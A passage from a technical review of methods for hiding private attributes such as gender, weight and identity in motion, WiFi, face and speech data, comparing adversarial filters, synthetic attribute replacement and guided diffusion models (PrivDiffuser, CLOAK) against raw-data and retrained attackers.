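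Both scores can be correct. Yang and Ardakanian estimate what a service would learn by running an existing gender classifier on data from MaSS, while Chen and colleagues estimate what it could learn by adapting its classifier. Only Chen and colleagues trained MaSS to hide identity as well as gender, so the difference between the scores doesn't precisely measure the effect of retraining.

### Many records from one person

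All of these scores are for single records, but a fitness app sends a new motion window every few seconds. Suppose an attacker is right about a two-class attribute 55% of the time for men and women alike. That accuracy can correspond to a leak of as little as 0.007 bits per record. If the attacker classifies n records from one person, with n odd, and takes the majority answer, the probability p of being right on one record gives

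probability that the majority is right = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are right. With p = 55%, the majority is right about 84% of the time for 101 records and 99.9% for 1,001. At two and a half seconds per window, 1,001 windows take about 42 minutes to record. Halving the attacker's advantage, from 55% to 52.5%, means that about four times as many records are needed for the same result.

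A limit on the leak from one record, such as the allowance m in MaSS, therefore doesn't limit the total leak when a person releases thousands of records.

This calculation assumes that the attacker's errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one record does not make a mistake on the next more likely. Real recordings violate this assumption in at least two ways. One is that researchers often cut motion data into overlapping windows. Yang and Ardakanian's windows contain 128 readings and start 10 readings apart, so neighbouring windows share 92% of their data. Counting each window as a separate vote would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

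The attacker may also repeat an error across a person's records, even when the windows don't overlap. A woman whose walk resembles that of most men in the training data may be misclassified nearly every time. In the extreme case, the attacker is always right about 55% of people and always wrong about the rest, so combining more records doesn't raise its accuracy above 55%. Even a correlation of 0.05 between being right on one record and being right on another from the same person lowers the accuracy of a majority vote over 1,001 records from 99.9% to about 67%.

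Dependence between records can also help the attacker, so an obfuscator that leaks nothing from single records may still fail to protect someone who releases several. In the AudioMNIST speaker codes described earlier, each man has one fixed code, and each woman's recordings are divided at random among four of the men's codes. A single code reveals nothing about gender, but if two recordings from one account have different codes, the speaker must be a woman. The chance that five recordings from a woman all have the same code is only 1 in 256, so a few recordings reveal gender almost perfectly.

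An obfuscator's use of randomness also affects how much an attacker gains by pooling records. *The VoicePrivacy 2022 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2022), the rules for a competition in hiding speakers' identities, distinguishes between altering all of a speaker's recordings with the same settings and choosing new settings for each recording. If the settings change, an attacker who pools the recordings can average out some of the randomness. Reusing the same settings avoids this but makes it easier to tell which recordings come from the same speaker. This matters less when the service already knows which account they came from.

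Researchers have tested pooling more directly for identity than for attributes such as gender. In *Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization*, Garg, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2026) used telephone conversations altered by voice conversion to hide the speaker. Their attacker had to decide whether two sets of 5, 10 or 15 utterances came from the same person, and it was consistently more accurate with larger sets. With five utterances, using the words as well as the sound reduced the error rate by more than 15% compared with sound alone.

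The best results came from combining the detailed features of all the utterances before condensing them into a description of the speaker. A majority vote discards those details, so it may underestimate what an attacker can do by pooling utterances.

People whom one attacker consistently misclassifies may not be safe from another. *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* (2026) compares several attackers and anonymization methods, and finds that few speakers were consistently easy or hard to identify. The risk to each speaker depended strongly on the attacker and the method.

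The gender experiments in *PASS* and *CLOAK* score each record separately, so they don't show how much pooling records would help an attacker. MotionSense would be a poor dataset for measuring this because it covers only 24 people, although Chen and colleagues cut it into 74,324 windows. Misclassifying one more person would lower per-person accuracy by about four percentage points.

### Whether attackers can get labelled released records

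Retraining is arguably less of a worry because the attacker needs released records together with their true private labels. In their main tests, Yang and Ardakanian assume that the service knows nothing about its users beyond the data and doesn't know whether the data has been obfuscated. Chen and colleagues note in *MaSS* that they would not publish the private labels, and they present their one retraining test as a case where the attacker has somehow obtained them.

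But withholding these labels doesn't stop an attacker who can run a labelled public dataset through the obfuscator. *Differentially Private Speaker Anonymization* (2022) assumes the attacker fully knows the method and has a large public collection of labelled speech, along with some original recordings of the target speaker. Many services also ask for gender or date of birth at registration, which would give them labels for some of the released records.

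An organization can make the attack harder by not sharing the obfuscator. Samuelson proposes keeping the encoder in a trusted environment and releasing only its output, so that an outsider cannot freely run labelled records through it. This could work for a hospital that sends altered records to a research group, but not for a phone app that includes the obfuscator.

The assumption that the service doesn't know about the obfuscation is also weak for some methods. A service receiving data from MaSS would see its activity recognition fail for those users, a strong hint that the data had been altered. The assumption is more plausible when the obfuscated data still works with frozen models.

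A service that suspects nothing today may still keep the records. If it later obtains the obfuscator or some labels, it can train a new classifier and apply it to all its stored records, including those from people who have since stopped using the app.

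## Replacing the attribute with a random synthetic value

Removing an attribute can leave visible traces. A face with its smile smoothed away may have an unnaturally blurred mouth, so a recipient can tell that the picture has changed, and software trained on ordinary photographs may misread it. *Adversarial representation learning for synthetic replacement of private attributes* (Martinsson, Listo Zec and colleagues, 2020) describes an obfuscator that replaces the removed attribute with a random value. It removes the smile, then chooses at random, with even odds, whether the released face smiles. The aim is an ordinary-looking face whose expression is unrelated to the original one.

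### A filter followed by a generator

The obfuscator consists of two networks. The filter f takes the original picture X and random numbers Z₁, and produces a filtered picture F = f(X, Z₁). The generator g takes F, a new value S' for the private attribute and more random numbers Z₂, and produces the released picture X' = g(F, S', Z₂). S' is 0 or 1 with equal probability, regardless of the true value S.

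The filter trains against an attacker h_f, as in GAP:

min over f, max over h_f: −L_f(f, h_f), with the average of d(F, X) at most D

L_f is the attacker's average error in predicting S from F. As before, d measures distortion and D is the limit on it. In a variant that worked better, the filter maximizes the entropy of the attacker's prediction, as Roy and Boddeti proposed.

The generator trains against a discriminator h_g, a classifier with three possible answers: "smiling", "not smiling" and "fake". The discriminator learns to give the true label for original photographs and "fake" for the generator's pictures, so it minimizes

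average of ℓ(h_g(X), S) + average of ℓ(h_g(X'), "fake")

where ℓ is the cross-entropy. Training adjusts the generator to make the discriminator answer with the new value instead. The generator minimizes

average of ℓ(h_g(X'), S') + λ · max(0, average of d(X', X) − D)²

The second term is zero while the average distortion stays within the budget, and a λ of 100,000 heavily penalizes exceeding it. A discriminator that only distinguished real images from fake ones would accept any realistic face, including one with its original smile. If it only distinguished smiling faces from unsmiling ones, it might accept a crude mark in place of a mouth.

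When the finished obfuscator runs, the generator knows nothing about the true expression except what is left in F. The leaks must therefore satisfy

I(X'; S) ≤ I(F; S)

The generator can reduce the leak of the private attribute but can't add to it, so the released picture is at least as safe as the filtered one against an attacker of unlimited skill.

### Why a generator alone would give the attribute away

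Without the filter, the coin toss still matches the true expression half the time, and the easiest way for the generator to stay within the distortion budget is then to return the photograph untouched. Otherwise, it has to edit the face. An attacker who can tell edited pictures from untouched ones can work out the true expression, because an untouched smile is genuine and an edited smile belongs to someone who wasn't smiling. If the attacker reads the visible expression perfectly and detects edits with 90% accuracy, they are right about the true expression 90% of the time. A retrained attacker doesn't need a separate edit detector, since it can learn the signs of editing from the true labels.

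If the filter removes every expression, the generator has to draw a new one for everybody. Every released picture is then synthetic, so detecting that a picture is synthetic reveals nothing about the person. But if the filter leaves a faint smile in F, the generator may draw more convincing smiles for people who were really smiling than for people who weren't, and that difference in quality would again reveal the real expression.

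Rot, Peer and Štruc (2022), in *Detecting Soft-Biometric Privacy Enhancement*, study how to detect such edits in face pictures where software has suppressed traits such as age, gender or ethnicity.

### An experiment with two clusters of points

Martinsson and colleagues first illustrated the method with points on a plane. They drew 400,000 training points from two round clusters, centred at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and made cluster membership the private attribute. They then compared three obfuscators, capping the average distortion at values from 0.1 to 2.

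A filter trained to make the attacker wrong pushed the points across the boundary between the clusters. The two groups swapped sides but stayed separate, so an attacker could reverse the labels. A filter trained to make the attacker uncertain moved all the points towards the boundary. The full method sent each point into one of the two clusters at random, which mixed the groups almost completely. At every budget, this method gave the best trade-off between privacy and how far the points moved.

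The cluster centres are about 2.8 units apart, so moving every point to the boundary shifts the points by about 1.4 units on average. Moving a random half of the points to the other cluster and leaving the rest in place gives about the same average. But the randomly reassigned points look much like the original data, so software built for that data is more likely to work on them than on points gathered along the boundary, a pattern the original data never had. This example is easy because cluster membership is the only structure in the data, whereas a smile is connected to much else in a face.

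### Hiding a smile from a retrained attacker

Martinsson and colleagues ran their main experiments on CelebA photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They ran the training pictures through each finished obfuscator, trained a new attacker on the results with the true labels, and tested it on released pictures it hadn't seen. They measured usefulness with frozen task models for other attributes, such as age and makeup. Few earlier or later designers used this demanding combination of a retrained attacker and frozen task models.

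The table gives the retrained attacker's accuracy for smiling, where 50% is about the level of guessing.

| Distortion budget | Generator only | Filter only | Filter and generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90.7% | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| 0.005 | 91.2% | 89.9% | 85.9% |
| 0.01 | 91.5% | 89.8% | 83.2% |
| 0.05 | 78.7% | 69.2% | 54.1% |

The combination did best at every budget, and the generator alone did worst, as expected from the edit-detection argument. But the combination hid the smile well only at the largest budget. At a budget of 0.01, the attacker was still right five times out of six, so most of the improvement came from allowing larger changes to the picture.

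Those larger changes also make the data less useful. Across the four private attributes they tried (smiling, gender, lipstick and age), Martinsson and colleagues found that replacement generally kept the other attributes more predictable than the filter alone did at the same level of privacy. At the highest distortion they compared, this advantage disappeared for gender and lipstick, although replacement still hid them considerably better.

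The scores are for single pictures, but Martinsson and colleagues allow the attacker to query the obfuscator any number of times, with a new random value drawn each time. Someone with several releases of the same photograph could ignore the changing smile and study what stays constant, which is where any trace of the original value would be.

Ordinary attribute editing gave no protection. Martinsson and colleagues used StarGAN, a network that changes features such as hair colour or expression in photographs, to set the smile at random. The results looked convincing to people, but retrained attackers identified the true expression about 90% of the time. The researchers suggest that StarGAN's cycle-consistency loss may be the cause. This loss is lower when the network can restore the original picture from the edited one, so it encourages edits that are easy to undo. However, they tried several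 weights for this loss, including zero, so it is probably not the whole explanation. StarGAN also has no filter, which leaves it open to edit detection.

Later attacks on other face obfuscators support this caution about convincing pictures. In *PrivacyProber*, Rot, Peer and Štruc (2022) tried to recover suppressed attributes from altered photographs in three public collections. They recovered considerable information against every technique, though some resisted much better than others.

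### Fooling a fixed classifier

Martinsson and colleagues also measured how often a classifier trained on original photographs gave the new, random value when it saw a released picture.

| Replaced attribute | Budget 0.001 | Budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 82.4% | 91.2% |
| Gender | 72.9% | 90.3% |
| Lipstick | 62.2% | 90.6% |
| Young | 59.2% | 67.7% |

These figures measure how convincing the replacement is, so a high one does not imply strong privacy. At the smallest budget, the fixed classifier detected the new expression in 82.4% of the pictures, yet the retrained attacker recovered the true one from 88.7%. Both are possible because a picture can show a clear new smile and still contain traces of the old expression.

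The synthetic expression matches the true one in half of the pictures, and a raw-data attacker's classifier predicts a different expression from the synthetic one in only 17.6% of them. The attacker can therefore be right about the true expression in at most 50% + 17.6% = 67.6% of the pictures.

### Traits that change together

In CelebA, people wearing lipstick are mostly women. When Martinsson and colleagues replaced lipstick at random, the apparent gender of the faces changed with it. Classifiers' predictions for the released pictures had a correlation of −0.44 between lipstick and gender (with men coded as 1) and 0.47 between lipstick and heavy makeup. Because the lipstick was random, these correlations can't come from the people in the photographs. Either the generator made faces look more feminine when it added lipstick, or the classifiers used lipstick to predict gender. The first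 explanation seems likely to account for at least part of the effect, because the generator learned what lipstick looks like mostly from pictures of women.

Some of this change is necessary for privacy. If the generator removed the lipstick but left an obviously female face, an attacker could still guess that the person had been wearing it. But the change also removes some of the gender information that a recipient may have wanted to keep, as the general limit on correlated attributes requires.

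Hiding whether someone is smiling similarly conflicts with preserving high cheekbones. In the original pictures, the two traits have a correlation of 0.68. Each appears in roughly half of the pictures, so the two labels agree about 84% of the time, and anyone who can recognize the original cheekbones can infer the smile with about that accuracy. If no attacker can really infer the smile with more than 54.1% accuracy at the largest budget, no classifier can recognize high cheekbones in the pictures released at that budget with more than about 70% accuracy. Martinsson and colleagues counted high cheekbones among the attributes to preserve, so part of the lost usefulness was unavoidable.

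One response is to give the shared features their own code. *CAD-VAE* (2025) describes a network with one code for gender, one for smiling and one for features related to both. Swapping the gender and shared codes together adds makeup to female faces and a mustache to male ones, even though no one specified these associations. The method was designed for fairness, so this result is evidence about editing rather than about what an attacker could infer.

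Changing only one part of a picture can leave signs of the private attribute elsewhere. *PRIVATEEDIT* (2026) describes a system that masks the face before sending a photograph to an image-editing service. Masking made age group somewhat harder to classify but left gender classification largely unaffected, probably because hairstyle, jawline and clothing remained visible. A generator that replaced only the masked region would have the same problem.

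### How much the new value contributes

Martinsson and colleagues conclude that replacing an attribute protects it better than removing it. A later experiment suggests that the main benefit of replacement may be that the data stays more useful. In *Decouple-and-Sample*, Singh, Garza and colleagues (2022) trained an encoder to describe each face with 32 numbers, eight for the private attribute and 24 for everything else. They compared setting the eight private numbers to zero, adding noise to them, and replacing them with a random sample from the range of values found in the dataset.

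The motivating example is a hospital that wants a company to build a program for estimating age from faces, but doesn't want to reveal any patient's age. Blanking out age would make the pictures useless for building the program. With replacement, the hospital can release each picture with its synthetic age, and the company can learn how age generally shows in a face without learning how old any patient is.

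The table shows how well a classifier trained on released pictures and labels worked on original photographs. It also shows how often an attacker fine-tuned on released pictures correctly predicted the true value of the private attribute, which was race in UTKFace and gender in CelebA.

| Treatment | UTKFace, classifier | UTKFace, attacker | CelebA, classifier | CelebA, attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
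| Zeros | 20.8% | 49.8% | 70.4% | 71.8% |
| Noise | 20.8% | 49.1% | 62.0% | 71.3% |
| Random sample | 52.1% | 47.4% | 81.7% | 69.6% |

Sampling made the data much more useful for this purpose but lowered the attacker's accuracy by only about two percentage points. The small drop makes sense if most of the leak came from the other 24 numbers, which all three treatments left unchanged. The attacker's accuracy also stayed above the majority baseline, which is 44% for race in UTKFace and about 58% for gender in CelebA. Singh and colleagues draw their samples under differential privacy, but they acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover leakage from the remaining numbers.

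With motion data, too, the result depends on the removal step. Hajihassnai and colleagues tested ObscureNet on MotionSense, giving the decoder either the opposite gender every time or one picked at random. With the opposite gender, an attacker trained on raw data identified gender correctly 17.0% of the time, but one retrained on a labelled fifth of the released records was correct 94.5% of the time. With a random gender, the figures were 54.3% and 78.2%. Randomness helped, but the encoder still left enough information about gender for a retrained attacker to use. Yang and Ardakanian later chose a randomized version of ObscureNet as the baseline for PrivDiffuser because it resists this attack better.

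### Synthetic voices

Some of the same researchers applied the filter and generator to speech. In *Adversarial representation learning for private speech generation*, Ericsson, Östberg and colleagues (2020) converted AudioMNIST recordings into spectrograms, which show how loud each frequency band is at each moment. Their system, PCMelGAN, removes the speaker's gender from the spectrogram, adds a randomly chosen one and uses MelGAN, an existing network, to turn the result back into sound.

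At the smallest distortion budget, a gender classifier trained on original recordings was right 49.1% of the time on the new audio, compared with 52.2% when Ericsson and colleagues used only the filter. A digit classifier was right 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.8% with only the filter, so adding the synthetic gender made the digits easier for an existing classifier to recognize. Much of the digit error came from converting the spectrograms to audio. On the spectrograms themselves, digit accuracy was 81.1% with the generator and 84.1% without it.

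The gender result is weak evidence of privacy. If the synthetic gender is random and convincing, a classifier will be right half the time, no matter how much of the original voice remains. Only a test with a retrained attacker could show whether the filter had worked, and Ericsson and colleagues didn't run one. Their test set also had only four speakers, two men and two women.

Later systems used different substitutes. In *Protecting gender and identity with disentangled speech representations*, Stoidis and Cavallaro (2021) separated the words of a recording from the speaker's gender and rebuilt the speech from the two parts. In one setting, they chose the gender at random. In *Generating gender-ambiguous voices for privacy-preserving speech recognition*, Stoidis and Cavallaro (2022) dropped the filter and aimed for a voice between male and female. Their generator, GenGAN, receives a gender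 value close to 0.5, where 0 and 1 stand for the two genders. They compared the methods on LibriSpeech, a collection of people reading books aloud.

| Speech | Gender classified correctly | Word accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 95.6% |
| Converted to a spectrogram and back | 89.0% | 93.2% |
| Random gender (2021) | 50.0% | 26.8% |
| PCMelGAN | 48.4% | 66.8% |
| GenGAN | 53.6% | 76.6% |

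GenGAN kept the most words recognizable, while a speech recognizer could hardly transcribe the output of the random-gender method. Stoidis and Cavallaro assume that the attacker doesn't know the speech was altered, so all their gender figures come from a classifier trained on original speech. We therefore can't tell from these figures which method removed the most gender information.

### Random and neutral voices after retraining

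*Reference-free Adversarial Sex Obfuscation in Speech* (Qu, Panariello and colleagues, 2025) tests a system called RASO against a retrained attacker. RASO is designed to produce a neutral voice. It shifts each speaker's average pitch towards the combined average for men and women, similarly adjusts the resonances of the voice, and is trained to make the output of a fixed sex classifier uncertain. The paper compares RASO with an earlier method for removing evidence of sex and with a speaker anonymizer that replaces each voice with an artificial one, usually of random sex.

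The reported metric is the equal error rate, which is the classifier's error rate when it misclassifies men and women equally often. Guessing gives 50%, so a rate closer to 50% means better protection.

| Speech | Error of classifier trained on original speech | Error after retraining | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.2% | – | 1.8% |
| Earlier sex-removal method | 36.9% | 16.4% | 2.5% |
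| Replacement voice of random sex | 48.6% | 32.2% | 5.9% |
| RASO | 55.4% | 47.3% | 2.5% |

The replacement voices looked almost perfectly safe against the first classifier, but a retrained attacker identified the speaker's sex correctly about 68% of the time. With RASO, the attacker stayed close to chance. The anonymizer was designed to hide identity and had no filter trained to remove sex, so this comparison is weak evidence about random replacement done properly. It therefore does little to contradict the two-cluster experiment, where random replacement beat moving everything to the boundary.

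RASO's 55.4% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from the classifier that RASO trained against. The 47.3% is better evidence, especially as the 40 test speakers weren't in the training data, but 40 speakers is a small sample and the test used only one kind of attacker. RASO also trains with a cycle-consistency loss, the kind of loss that Martinsson and colleagues suspected of making StarGAN's edits easy to undo, and a stronger attacker might be able to exploit that.

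Replacing a person's identity differs from replacing an attribute, and some recent work on faces deliberately keeps the attributes. *Reverse Personalization* (2025) describes a system that gives a photograph a new identity while matching the original person's age, sex and race, and measures the system's success by whether classifiers still find the same values. Together, those attributes can identify a person. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) describes an attack that infers a profile of several attributes from one anonymized utterance and compares it with the profiles of known speakers. The profiles still posed a privacy risk, even though the attacker inferred some attributes wrongly.

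## Generating new data with a guided diffusion model

Replacing an attribute with a random value can fail because the rest of the record still contains traces of the original value. A diffusion model takes much less from the original record, because it generates the released record from random noise and uses the original only to guide the process. Yang and Ardakanian built two obfuscators this way, mainly for sensor data, called PrivDiffuser and its faster successor, CLOAK (December 2025).

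### From noise to a recording

A diffusion model learns to undo gradual damage. During training, the software mixes each original recording x₀ with more and more random noise over 1,000 steps. After t steps, the mixture is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ε is the noise and ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t increases. In PrivDiffuser, the last mixture contains the original signal at only about 0.6% of its strength. A neural network receives x_t and t and learns to predict the noise. Its loss is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the actual noise.

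To generate a recording, the software starts with pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the software removes part of it, and the cycle repeats. PrivDiffuser and CLOAK both use 50 cycles. Without guidance, this would produce a realistic recording of a random activity, not tied to any particular person.

### Toward the activity and away from the gender

The released recording has to show the same activity as the original. In PrivDiffuser, a small classifier first learns to recognize activity, and one of its last layers condenses each original recording into a feature vector z of 60 numbers. The diffusion network trains with z as an extra input. Yang and Ardakanian use z instead of a label such as "jogging" because it describes the movement in more detail, which makes the released data more realistic.

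A separate classifier estimates the probability p(s) that a recording comes from someone in the user's true private class, s. In each cycle, the obfuscator replaces the predicted noise with

ε(x_t, z) + w_U · [ε(x_t, z) − ε(x_t)] + w_S · √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇ log p(s | z, x̂₀)

Here ε(x_t, z) is the network's prediction with the activity features, and ε(x_t) is its prediction without them. The difference in brackets is the effect of the features, and the weight w_U amplifies it. If one number in the prediction is 0.6 with the features and 0.5 without them, a w_U of 2.5 gives 0.85. A higher w_U makes the activity easier to recognize.

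The last term guides the recording away from the private class. The gradient, ∇, is the direction of change that would make the user's true gender easier to recognize. Adding it to the noise estimate makes the software remove some evidence of gender along with the noise. The weight w_S sets the strength of this effect. The private classifier takes x̂₀, the network's current estimate of the finished recording, as input instead of the noisy mixture, because Yang and Ardakanian had trouble training it on noisy data.

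For a two-class attribute, the last term has the same weakness as adversarial training that tries to make the attacker wrong. Its push, 1 − p(s), grows as the recording starts to look like the opposite gender, so the designer has to choose w_S carefully to avoid overshooting. Rewarding the probability of the opposite gender directly would instead give a push of p(s), which shrinks as the recording changes.

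### Hiding attributes that nobody listed

When w_S is zero, the released record depends on the original only through z. For any attribute S, whether or not anyone listed it, the leak therefore satisfies

I(X'; S) ≤ I(z; S)

If z contained only the activity, and activity were unrelated to gender, weight and height, the diffusion model would fill in those traits at random, based on the people in its training data. Yang and Ardakanian call this approach "white-listing", because the user names what the data may reveal rather than everything they must hide. An adversarially trained obfuscator, in contrast, needs labels for each attribute it hides.

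Entanglement limits this protection because the activity itself may be correlated with an unlisted attribute, and because the features may describe more than the activity. For example, how hard a foot lands helps distinguish jogging from walking, but it may also differ between men and women.

The table shows how well a raw-data attacker did when PrivDiffuser used only the activity guidance. WiFi-HAR, the only new dataset, contains radio signals that change as people move between a WiFi transmitter and its receivers. It covers ten people doing four activities.

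| Dataset | Unlisted attribute | Attacker on original data | Attacker on released data | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MotionSense | Gender | 93.5% | 51.3% | 50% |
| WiFi-HAR | Weight, two groups | 99.1% | 52.8% | 50% |
| MobiAct | Gender | 97.5% | 67.3% | 50% |
| MobiAct | Weight, three groups | 91.7% | 55.9% | 33.3% |

Another measurement by Yang and Ardakanian suggests that activity guidance alone may hide less than it seems to. It lowered their neural estimate of the mutual information between MobiAct recordings and gender only from 0.683 to 0.643. If those figures are in nats and correct, the best possible attacker could identify gender with at least 96% accuracy. The estimator trains on released recordings with their true labels, so it works much like a retrained attacker.

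The two tests are not fully comparable. The mutual-information test used a w_U of 5.8 rather than 3.8, and a neural estimate can be too high if the network memorizes its training examples. But the gap between 67% and 96% is large, so much of the apparent protection probably comes from using an attacker that was not trained on generated data.

Accuracy can also be a misleading measure of how well a method protects attributes it wasn't told to hide. Yang and Ardakanian hid gender in MobiAct and tested whether the attacker could still infer weight group. The attacker was 61.4% accurate on ObscureNet's output and 49.4% accurate on PrivDiffuser's, so they concluded that ObscureNet failed to protect weight. However, the attacker had put every ObscureNet recording in the lightest group, so its answers contained no information about weight.

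On PrivDiffuser's output, the attacker correctly classified 54.8%, 46.0% and 37.4% of the recordings in the three groups, a balanced accuracy of 46.1%, compared with 33.3% for giving everyone the same answer. This particular attacker learned more about weight from PrivDiffuser's data than from ObscureNet's, the reverse of their ranking by overall accuracy. It still learned far less than from the original recordings, where its balanced accuracy was 93%.

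### PrivDiffuser's penalty for mixing the attributes

Guiding a recording away from "man" may also guide it away from "jogging" if the private classifier has learned to associate the two. PrivDiffuser therefore trains that classifier with a penalty:

loss = cross-entropy for S + w · Î(z_S; U)

where z_S is the private classifier's own feature vector, and Î is a neural network's estimate of how much information z_S contains about activity. The penalty favours signs of gender that don't depend on what the person is doing. For MobiAct, Yang and Ardakanian set w to 8.

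They tested each part of PrivDiffuser by hiding gender in MobiAct. A raw-data attacker predicted gender, and a frozen task model recognized activity.

| Data | Gender attack accuracy | Activity accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| Activity guidance only | 67.3% | 98.0% |
| With guidance away from gender | 49.7% | 97.1% |
| Full method, with the penalty | 51.4% | 97.4% |
| ObscureNet, for comparison | 52.0% | 97.2% |

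Guidance away from gender made by far the largest difference. The penalty recovered about a third of a percentage point of activity accuracy, while the gender attacker's accuracy moved slightly further from 50%. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the version with only activity guidance used a higher w_U than the other two. The higher w_U probably helped activity recognition and may also have increased gender leakage.

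The penalty helped more when the private attribute was weight. On MobiAct, it raised activity accuracy from 94.9% to 97.0%, and the weight attacker did slightly worse. On MotionSense and WiFi-HAR, the penalty changed activity accuracy by at most 0.04 points, so its benefit depends heavily on the data.

The activity accuracies understate the loss of usefulness because some activities are much rarer than others. The F1 score for activity fell from 91.9% on the original data to 85.5% with the full method. The task model recognized 95.1% of the original recordings of people climbing stairs but only 90.8% of the released ones. Yang and Ardakanian's published code for PrivDiffuser has the journal's "Reproduced" label, which is good evidence for the reported figures but doesn't show whether the attacker was strong enough.

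### CLOAK's latent space and contrastive encoder

CLOAK runs the diffusion process on a compressed description of the recording. An autoencoder first condenses each window of motion data into 60 numbers, which represent a point in a "latent space". A MotionSense window contains 256 numbers, so the diffusion network has much less to process. The network generates 60 new numbers from noise, and the autoencoder's decoder turns them into a recording in the original format.

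CLOAK also changes how the activity features are learned. Its encoder compares each recording with another recording of the same activity and with several recordings of different activities. The loss is

−log [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / ( exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(z, z⁻)/τ) ) ]

where z⁺ comes from the same activity, each z⁻ comes from a different one, sim measures how similar two feature vectors are, and τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between them. The loss is low when two recordings of jogging have similar features and a recording of walking has different ones.

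CLOAK and MaSS both use the InfoNCE loss, but MaSS uses it to preserve what distinguishes one record from another. CLOAK treats a man's jogging and a woman's jogging as a match, so the loss discourages features that distinguish them. The encoder doesn't need labels for gender or any other private attribute.

Yang and Ardakanian state that this argument assumes the training data contains many pairs of recordings that share the useful attribute but differ in the private one, and that the two attributes are not strongly correlated. If nearly all the joggers in the training data were men, the encoder would rarely have to ignore gender to match their recordings.

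Their measurements on AudioMNIST, where the useful attribute is the spoken digit, support the argument. The estimated information about the digit kept rising during training. Information about gender, age, accent and identity rose until about the fifth pass through the data, then fell by 57% to 67% by the thirtieth. But a substantial part remained, even though AudioMNIST is an easy case because the digit is unrelated to the speaker.

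If the encoder removed every difference between recordings of the same activity, its features would amount to a label, and the phone could send the word "jogging" instead. A generated recording would work with an existing app, but it would contain no more information about the person's movements than that word. CLOAK keeps some of the differences. In an example from MotionSense, the released recording preserves the overall trend and the spacing of the peaks but changes the signal's range and fine detail. Preserving the trend and spacing probably makes the data more useful, but the timing of someone's steps may also contain information about their height or gender.

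### Results on motion, WiFi and speech

The table compares the two diffusion methods using frozen task models. The last two columns show, in percentage points, how far a raw-data attacker's accuracy was from uniform guessing.

| Dataset and private attribute | Useful accuracy, original | Useful accuracy, PrivDiffuser | Useful accuracy, CLOAK | Attacker's distance, PrivDiffuser | Attacker's distance, CLOAK |
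|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MotionSense, gender | 97.5% | 96.3% | 97.2% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| MobiAct, gender | 98.9% | 97.4% | 98.2% | 1.43 | 0.06 |
| MobiAct, weight | 98.9% | 97.0% | 98.2% | 2.45 | 0.14 |
| WiFi-HAR, weight | 97.8% | 88.2% | 95.4% | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| AudioMNIST, gender | 98.9% | – | 98.8% | – | 0.34 |

CLOAK's advantage in usefulness is clearest on the WiFi-HAR data, where it kept activity accuracy about seven points higher than PrivDiffuser did. This is a lenient test, though, because Yang and Ardakanian cut the signals into windows that overlap by half, then divided the windows at random between training and testing. Many test windows therefore share readings with training windows.

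These are good results for frozen task models, which performed very poorly on MaSS's output in the same experiments.

The privacy columns are weaker evidence. Yang and Ardakanian say they chose PrivDiffuser's weights to bring the attacker's accuracy close to guessing, and they chose CLOAK's by searching over many combinations. An accuracy of almost exactly 50% therefore shows that tuning the weights can bring this kind of attacker to the desired score, but the data may still contain information about gender. The classifier that supplies the gradient and the attacker are both trained on original data, so they may rely on similar clues and fail for similar reasons.

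CLOAK also hid unlisted attributes from raw-data attackers better than PrivDiffuser did. When gender was hidden in MobiAct, the attacker inferring weight was 8.6 points from uniform guessing with CLOAK and 16.1 points with PrivDiffuser. On AudioMNIST, attackers against CLOAK were within 3.2 points of uniform guessing for age and 0.5 points for identity.

Unlisted attributes lose some of this protection when the user wants to preserve more useful attributes. Yang and Ardakanian repeated the AudioMNIST test with both digit and accent as useful attributes. Accuracy was 98.1% for digit and 79.2% for accent, but the attackers' distance from guessing rose to 17.9 points for age and 15.6 for identity. A recording that reveals the speaker's accent narrows down who they are, especially among only 60 people.

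A similar conflict appeared on MobiAct when activity and weight were both useful and gender was private. CLOAK kept weight accuracy at 80.2%, down from 91.7%, and the gender attacker was 8.8 points from guessing. Yang and Ardakanian found that raising w_S would hide gender better but reduce the data's usefulness further. CLOAK's face results show the same problem, since hiding age damaged user ID recognition much more than hiding gender did.

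### Adjusting the balance without retraining

The weights w_U and w_S take effect only when the software generates a recording, so a user can strengthen or weaken the protection without retraining anything. To hide a different attribute, the designer has to train only a new private classifier, which has about 230,000 parameters in CLOAK and 34 million in PrivDiffuser. Changing the useful attribute still requires a new diffusion model, because that model trains with the useful features as input.

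This is a large practical advantage over adversarial training, which would need 28 obfuscators to cover every combination of gender, age and weight at four strengths. A designer using guided diffusion would need one diffusion model and three private classifiers, with a separate gradient term for each attribute the user wants to hide.

Hiding several attributes at once worked well in tests with raw-data attackers. On MobiAct, CLOAK hid gender and weight with 98.3% activity accuracy, and both attackers' accuracy was within 0.8 percentage points of guessing. PrivDiffuser hid gender, weight and identity, which reduced activity accuracy to 93.8%. Its gender and weight attackers stayed close to guessing, but the identity attacker was right 15.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for guessing among 36 people.

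Choosing the weights is less convenient than changing them. On MotionSense, raising CLOAK's w_U to about 6 improved activity recognition, but higher values mainly made gender easier to infer and weakened the effect of w_S. The best settings also vary between datasets and attributes. Yang and Ardakanian set PrivDiffuser's w_S to 0.05 for gender on MotionSense, 0.5 for gender on MobiAct and 1.5 for weight on MobiAct. A user who changes a weight can't tell how much protection the new value gives unless someone has already tested it against an attacker.

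### Computing cost

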